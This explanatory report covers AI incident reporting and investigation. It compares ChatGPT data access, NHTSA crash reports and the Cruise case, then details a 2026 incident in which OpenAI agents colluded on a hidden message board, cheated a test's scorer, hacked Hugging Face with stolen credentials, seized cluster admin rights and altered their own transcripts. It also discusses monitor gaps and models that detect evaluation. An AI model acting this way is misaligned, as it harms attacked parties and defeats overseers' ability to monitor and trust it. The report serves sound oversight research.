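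The right to public data will probably yield little from ChatGPT, since most of its answers are visible only to the person who asked. Vetted researchers could obtain much more, such as data on how ChatGPT selects and ranks the sources it cites, or on which kinds of medical question lead it to unreliable websites. If the Commission accepts that ordinary chat is a related system, they could also request the results of tests that OpenAI ran before a change such as the April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users. Research on children or mental health might require the conversations themselves, and the coordinator would have to decide whether to allow access to de-identified text in a secure environment or only to statistics.

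Article 40 does not require OpenAI to keep those conversations while a coordinator considers the request. Since OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, a researcher whose application took eight months could study only the chats users had not deleted.

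## Automated vehicles: compulsory crash reports to a regulator

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving their automated vehicles, usually within days. Automated driving is therefore one of the few uses of AI that a regulator already watches case by case while the public uses it. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, outsiders have to request a platform's data and may wait most of a year for an answer.

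The requirement, called the Standing General Order, is based on a 1966 law that lets NHTSA order any person to file reports or answer questions. NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects, which a manufacturer must then fix through a recall.

### Which crashes count

The order treats two kinds of technology differently. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets these deadlines:

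| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |
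| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |

A crash counts only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Without this margin, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control back to the driver a second before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

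The company has to report a crash even if its automated vehicle doesn't hit anything, such as when the vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post.

The deadline starts when the company has notice of the crash, which may come from the vehicle's own data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts, and it can correct the report later. NHTSA wants to hear while the evidence is fresh. EU law gives the provider of a high-risk AI system up to 15 days, in most cases, to report a serious incident.

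The order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of equipment or software. One of them is comma.ai, which makes a driver assistance system called openpilot. NHTSA began investigating openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

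Companies fill in a standard online form with details of the vehicle, the road, the damage and the worst injury anyone has alleged. They also state whether they have data from the crash and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. In a free-text narrative, they describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

### The 2025 changes and the cost of reporting

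Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update the report on the tenth day. The 2025 amendment replaced this with the five-day deadline. Companies also no longer have to file monthly reports when they have had no crashes, scheduled updates when they have no new information, or most duplicate reports of the same crash. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

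NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours, one for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) projects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and puts the total burden at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. The new total is equivalent to roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days and questioned NHTSA's estimates of the work involved. Another commenter wanted Level 2 systems removed from the order. NHTSA rejected both requests but acknowledged that some states have overlapping requirements. That overlap seems a better reason to complain than the time the federal form takes, since two hours is not much to spend reporting a crash that put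 somebody in hospital.

In May 2026 NHTSA said it would keep the order unchanged for now. The current version expires in April 2028, but the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

### What vehicles record

The quality of a crash report is limited by the evidence behind it, and vehicles differ greatly in what they record. An ordinary event data recorder stores a few seconds of readings, such as speed and braking, when it detects a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the total from about 10 readings to about 200. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*, a November 2025 notice, responds to petitions against this rule and proposes revisions.

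These readings show how the car moved, but they may not show whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, therefore requires a separate recorder that makes a timestamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so American investigators often depend on whatever else the manufacturer chose to record.

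Robotaxi companies usually record much more, because their vehicles carry many cameras and sensors and send data back to the company. The company involved in the best-known failure of crash reporting had plenty of evidence.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

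Cruise had a 45-second video with nine views that showed the impact and the dragging. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told officials, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including some who took part in the 3 October briefings to officials, knew about the dragging beforehand.

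What officials and the public learned from Cruise depended on who they were:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, 3 October | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA, meeting on 3 October | Connection problems stopped the video, and staff did not mention the dragging |
| NHTSA, later on 3 October | A copy of the full video |
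| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | Cruise says it played the full video; the DMV says it saw only part. Staff did not mention the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |
| NHTSA, written reports of 3 and 11 October | No mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, updated report of 3 November | The dragging |

The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

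Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video and letting it "speak for itself". Staff discussed whether to show all of it, and chose to because they didn't want to be "accused of hiding the ball", according to an internal message quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Managers were also preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. These factors and a poor internet connection may explain what happened in the meetings, but they don't excuse the written reports, from which Cruise omitted the dragging twice, eight days apart.

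For the review, the lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any of the regulators. A forensic search could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Cruise's logs showed which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs from the scene.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records the agency's position that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the two incomplete reports. At the current maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, the penalty for two reports left incomplete for 31 and 23 days would also be about $1.5 million. Cruise also checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report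 and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

The consent order gave NHTSA much more information than the ordinary crash reports do. It required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its software updates, known traffic violations, safety measures and miles driven in each postal area. But General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there was little time to see whether the arrangement worked.

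Cruise had a good recording of the crash, but its written account omitted part of what the recording showed. NHTSA could prove the omission because it had received a copy of the video before the first report. The DMV had to argue about what had appeared on a screen during a video call. The current form has companies state whether crash data exist but does not require them to attach the data. For deaths and serious injuries, it would be safer to require the recording along with the report, since a regulator could then compare the two without first suspecting a problem.

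### From a few reports to an investigation

Regulators can sometimes act on very few reports. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of similar crashes. In each case, the company's Full Self-Driving software was on when the car entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

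Four crashes were enough to suggest a specific weakness in fog, which NHTSA could then examine by demanding data and documents from Tesla. Estimating how often the software fails in fog would take far more crashes. The agency says Level 2 reports have informed many investigations.

Crash reports can't reveal a danger that has not yet caused a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers to present solutions for driverless cars that entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). A patient may die because a car delayed an ambulance, but the order would not require a report if the car touched nothing. NHTSA also declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It can still learn of such events from complaints and the news, and may investigate them.

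### What the public data can't show

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* it warns against using them to rank companies, mainly because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Suppose one operator has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. The first has 2 crashes per million miles and the second has 10, but the first looks four times as bad in the public files.

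Several commenters asked NHTSA to change what it collects, and its reply addresses adding mileage. The agency says the order is an early-warning system, not a way of comparing companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. That fairly describes NHTSA's own needs, but publishing mileage would let outsiders spot a rising crash rate before the agency decided to investigate. Robotaxi operators can evidently supply the data, since Cruise's consent order demanded mileage by postal area.

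Some companies also detect more of their crashes than others. A robotaxi operator usually knows about a crash within minutes. The maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may hear nothing unless the car transmits data or the owner gets in touch, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer with good monitoring can therefore appear more dangerous than one with poor monitoring. The order doesn't correct this, because it requires companies to report what they learn but not to look for further details.

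One crash can produce several reports, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA tries to link these reports, but if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong, it may fail to do so and count the crash twice in its charts. Companies have also sometimes confused automated driving systems with Level 2 assistance, which puts crashes in the wrong category.

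A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. These are probably the fields an outside researcher would most want. Without them, she may know that a car hit a cyclist on a dry street, but not which software was driving, whether it was designed for those conditions, or what the car did. The company has to justify each request, but NHTSA withholds the information until it rules on the request.

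Some commenters wanted independent checks on the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay them and add to companies' work, and that requirements such as "cryptographic audit ledgers" were outside the scope of a reporting order. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. This can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but it is less likely to reveal a missing detail like the one in the Cruise reports, which only the vehicle's own recording or a witness could supply.

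### Why crashes are easier to count than other harms

NHTSA defined a crash broadly and objectively so that companies would have to make few judgement calls. A crash happens at a specific time and place, and the events that make it reportable are visible, such as an air bag opening, an ambulance taking someone away or a truck towing the car. Police officers, hospitals and insurers often keep records of the same crash, so a company that does not report it risks someone else doing so.

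Most harm from a chatbot has none of these features. If a user follows bad medical advice, the injury may appear weeks later, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the conversation. The company has the transcript but doesn't know about the injury, and if it found out, it would still have to judge whether the advice caused it. Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent to miles driven, because a million requests for recipes carry much less risk than a million questions about medicine.

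Software agents fall in between. A simple rule would not have caught the agent that booked a Lisbon hotel for the wrong month, since every step succeeded. But other failures are nearly as definite as a collision. A rule could require a company to report within five days whenever an agent enters a computer system without permission, spends money without approval, deletes a customer's data or disables its own monitoring. This rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face as entry without permission, but it would not cover a chatbot that slowly encourages somebody's delusions.

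## The Hugging Face incident: outside investigators read OpenAI's records

California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from three outsiders whom OpenAI let read its records in July and August 2026. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

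The break-in arose during an internal evaluation in early July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that unintentionally included many impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on an improvised message board, where they mostly worked on ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

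### Six days at OpenAI

Greenblatt had questioned OpenAI in public before he became one of the investigators. In late July, days before he took that role, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that he had posted a 13-point list of things to explore, including whether the models had colluded.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how far they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked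 for the last question. The others resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations in a blog post a day earlier.

The plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full set of board messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
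| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | These transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | The transcripts covered most of the activity, and agents had altered some of them |

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

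METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The company also let them process more text through its models, raising their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Few academic groups could afford computing on that scale, so outsiders who investigate a similar incident will need either a large budget or similar help from the company.

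### Selecting the records

The agents had built their message board inside a storage system that OpenAI used for software packages. OpenAI copied that part of the system on 20 July and found about 20 million files and folders. The investigators received the roughly 1.2 million entries whose names began with a prefix the agents used for their messages. Most were fragments of files. After reassembly, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The investigators examined the remaining 18.8 million entries only with the help of an OpenAI researcher, and saw no sign of deliberate communication there.

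OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. Such a search quickly finds some of the attackers, but it misses steps not yet discovered, and nobody can tell from the results how many other agents took part.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one the investigators had proposed. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the message board followed by the agents' prefix. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Because the rule is simple, an outsider can see what it leaves out, which is any agent that never accessed the main board.

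### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues received 1,300 transcripts and needed to know how many were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, leaving out file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they couldn't find an agent, the transcripts were incomplete.

The investigators first tried this search on their second visit. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the senders of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six. It then ran a larger test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. The draft report that the investigators had submitted a few days earlier therefore covered less than a third of what had happened.

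The test went much better on the third visit. The search traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. It identified the author of another six, or the author of a script that sent the message, but not the action. It found no author for the last one.

The investigators used these results to estimate how many of the participants they had found and how much of the participants' behaviour they could read. The agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, since 99 of the 100 messages came from them. But the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of that activity, because most of them had gaps. Some ended early, and others had lost a stretch when the software reset an agent to an earlier state.

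By the usual statistical formula, 93 successes in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation supports the higher end of that range, since it suggests that resets erased only 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

The method is sound because the two records came from different sources. Agents wrote the messages on the board, while OpenAI's software recorded the transcripts. Dai and colleagues similarly exposed altered logs by comparing each one with a separate record. Wijk and colleagues used an AI agent to do the searching, but its mistakes would mostly have made the transcripts look less complete than they were. For example, it found three authors where OpenAI found six.

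The test still leaves out agents that never wrote on the main board. Some agents also passed messages through other parts of the same storage system or outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages within the storage system. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

Any messages deleted before OpenAI made its copy would also be missing. By 19 July, the day before the copy, agents had gained administrator rights on the computer cluster that ran the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they had no transcripts from the last few days. A tamper-evident log with its fingerprints stored outside the cluster would have shown whether any messages had been deleted or edited.

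Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These alterations seemed to be small and obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

Hugging Face also kept records. It shut the agents out on 13 July, according to both its own account and the transcripts. It counted about 17,600 automated actions in its analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator with both sets of records could check how many of those actions appear in the transcripts, which would test the transcripts against a log that OpenAI's agents did not write and OpenAI did not hold.

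### Actions without times

OpenAI's transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. The company said it could not reconstruct those times with the hours and computing power available. Without them, it was hard to tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it.

The investigators worked out the times from clues in the transcripts. Agents often saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that displays the date and time. Between two known times, the method assumes that every step took equally long. If an agent saw 14:00 at one step and 14:30 sixty steps later, the method places the twentieth step after the first at 14:10.

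To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because most of the hidden times came from stretches with many known times close together. The order of events over days is therefore reliable, but a claim that one agent acted a few minutes before another may be wrong.

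OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the investigators' figures were right to within a few minutes. The company evidently still had exact times for at least some actions. If it had stored them in the transcripts, the investigators could have spent part of their six days on other work.

### AI agents read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading without a break would need about 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

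Their main method was the sweep, a search of every transcript for one kind of behaviour. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Each worked roughly as follows:

1. The investigators described the behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people.
2. The model read every transcript in sections and listed the relevant entries, with an explanation and a score from 1 to 5 for importance.
3. Another agent read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up their context and wrote a report.
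4. The investigators checked some of the passages by hand.

The fourth step was the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

The agents also made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had thought about alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Results also depended heavily on how a search was worded. Under strict criteria, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%.

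Sol's bias was harder to correct than its carelessness. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

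Sol had also taken part in the attack. Copies of it had cooperated with other agents in work they knew was out of bounds, and more copies were now judging what those agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

This matters most for findings that something did not happen. A person can check a report of an altered transcript by opening that transcript, but would have to read everything to confirm that there were almost no attempts to deceive people. The investigators concluded that the agents rarely tried to hide from humans and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, a conclusion that depends heavily on Sol's reading. AI readers missed many of the altered logs in Dai and colleagues' tests, so the 7% figure for altered transcripts is probably too low. The investigators also expected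 this, because they knew of altered transcripts that the sweep had missed.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the technology editor Reed Albergotti (2026) treated the investigation as a test of whether people can use AI to counter dangerous AI, and concluded that the idea "came up short". That is too harsh, since the investigators could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. In a post that the newsletter The Code reproduced, the investigators argue that they had no strong reason to expect the models to sabotage the work. The post also predicts that such incidents will get harder to investigate.

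Future investigators could reduce the risk by having another company's model repeat the most important sweeps. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, asked whether OpenAI had allowed this. Investigators could also insert invented examples of deception into some transcripts and count how many the model finds. If it found only half, a sweep that reported no deception would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred.

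### What OpenAI could remove

The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and main terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, along with some figures on the size of the transcripts. It removed part of the method for estimating how much activity the resets had erased, so outsiders can't repeat that estimate.

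The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This statement is useful because the investigators could have withheld it if the company had cut a finding and refused to let them mention the cut. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment about what counts as important. The agreement, unlike the Digital Services Act's rules on audits, gave no regulator a right to the full version.

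The investigators published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

### Questions outside the agreement

The agreed dates suited an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, since the last serious attack on the company was on 13 July. But they left out the periods before and after the attack. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Its report also says that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the investigation did not cover what happened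 next, and that OpenAI's own account of it is minimal.

The agreement also excluded several subjects within the chosen dates:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised its security;
- whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

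The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done and much of their reasoning, but not why OpenAI had trained a model that behaved this way or whether it would happen again. The incident may have been part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

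METR had set out what a full investigation would need before this one began. The Decoder summarises its list, which asks for far more than OpenAI provided:

| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts covering just over 90% of activity on the main board |
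| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Ideally, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did so within seven weeks of the attack. But the missing items matter for preventing another such attack. Suppose the research model had often been rewarded in training for cheating with the help of other agents. A search of the training data might reveal this, and an ablation test could show whether removing those examples stopped the behaviour. Investigators could not establish either from transcripts of the incident alone.

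### How independent was it?

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, calls the arrangement "an excellent precedent". The investigators explain why in their full report: OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, its staff answered questions during a busy period, and the company supplied additional data several times.

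Critics in the LessWrong discussion objected to the size of the team, the narrow scope and the use of Sol. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite the investigators back. The same critic praised their work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested, once they learned that agents had begun coordinating before the period they could examine.

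The investigators concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say these concerns affected their judgement while they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A confidentiality clause would not reveal this pressure.

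Withdrawing would have been a mistake, because the public would have had only OpenAI's report, which contains almost no direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on LessWrong. The outside investigators also changed the accepted account of the incident. Platformer had reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, and it corrected itself after reading that most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer.

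The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the inquiry. OpenAI was free not to invite the investigators a third time. Without that visit, they would have had to publish after seeing less than a third of the activity, and they would not have learned that agents had successfully altered transcripts.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose removing that discretion. Their Guardian article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, calls for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, question employees and hire outside experts, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena would give the new body similar powers over serious AI incidents. It would open an investigation only after a clear trigger, limit it to that incident and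 protect some confidential information.

Such a body could have chosen its own dates and followed the agents past 13 July. The transcripts would still have been too long for people to read, and the body would probably have needed METR's staff or similar experts. Arnold and Llerena expect this need and want the agency to work with organisations like METR. The main advantage would be that the experts would no longer need the company's goodwill to be invited back.

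Legal powers might also help employees to speak. Later in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts in ways that used to be normal. OpenAI defended its decision, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who have seen a colleague lose his job may be more careful in a voluntary interview, whereas an official investigator could require their testimony. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but those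 agreements are voluntary too.

The duty to preserve wreckage would need adapting for AI. Crash investigators examine the damaged aircraft. The nearest equivalent in this incident was the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted so that nobody could run it. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company. But a legal duty could require a company to keep such a model in working order and let investigators test it on isolated computers to see whether it would do the same thing again.

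## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face investigators published their report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company was "unilaterally committing" to the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI and others, describes these pledges and reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

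Charnock and colleagues use "employee-like access" to mean roughly the access the company gives its own staff who assess similar risks, or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. This is a demanding standard, because these employees can usually question colleagues directly and open logs that nobody thought to mention.

METR had already tested the idea on a small scale in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The staff member found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

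The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. Transluce, a non-profit research lab now working with OpenAI, will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare their terms without piecing them together from blog posts.

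OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a security hole that an attacker could use, but there is less reason to delay a report that a company's training rewards deception, because outsiders can't exploit that in the same way.

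### Why testing the finished model is too late

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly acting against their developers to pursue unintended goals. Until recently, outside testers usually received only the final checkpoint, the version the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

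Companies use models internally long before release, and some of the most severe risks may arise then. A misaligned model might start an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every agent and what staff do after an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

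Apollo Research found that a model called Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors. But Argon also wrote more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. When asked whether it was being evaluated, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", referring to its written reasoning, which testers had hoped would be more candid than its answers.

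Assessors also have little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days.

Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if people accept this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because an unreleased model was behind most of the attack, and no test of a finished product would have included that model.

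### What METR would examine at OpenAI

OpenAI says it plans to conduct two assessments with METR. One would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training software rewards it when it succeeds, sometimes even if it cheated.

Mowshowitz quotes the access that OpenAI describes:

- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and which METR could run itself;
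- transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks, both in training and in tests;
- records from the software that monitors for misaligned behaviour.

These records are most useful together. Suppose a transcript shows a model deleting a failed test so that its code appears to pass. The monitoring records would show whether the company's software detected this. METR could also give similar tasks to earlier and later checkpoints to see whether the behavior became more common during training. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't run such tests because OpenAI had encrypted the main model. METR would also set its own priorities within the chosen run and revise its searches as it learned more.

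Reading the transcripts would take a lot of computing. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of computing credit on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each, although those transcripts were unusually long and were searched many times. A large training run could produce millions of transcripts, and even at $3 each, one million would cost $3 million to read. An assessor will therefore have to choose which ones to read, and a company that paid for the computing would have some influence over how many the assessor could read.

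METR's other assessment would examine the monitors that watch OpenAI's agents. METR published a proposal for such work in October 2026, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to it. METR had earlier stress-tested the company's monitors. Charnock and colleagues say an assessment of this kind should ask whether the monitors cover the agents' consequential actions, whether they reliably flag the harmful ones, and whether people review the flags properly.

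A weakness at any of these points undermines the others. Suppose the monitors cover 90% of harmful actions, flag 80% of those they cover, and staff properly review half the flags. The company would then catch:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

So nearly two-thirds of harmful actions would escape, although a report on the monitor's accuracy alone would show 80%. To discover this, an outsider would need not only to test the monitoring software but also to see a list of all the agents running at the company and the records of what staff did after each alarm.

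### The terms

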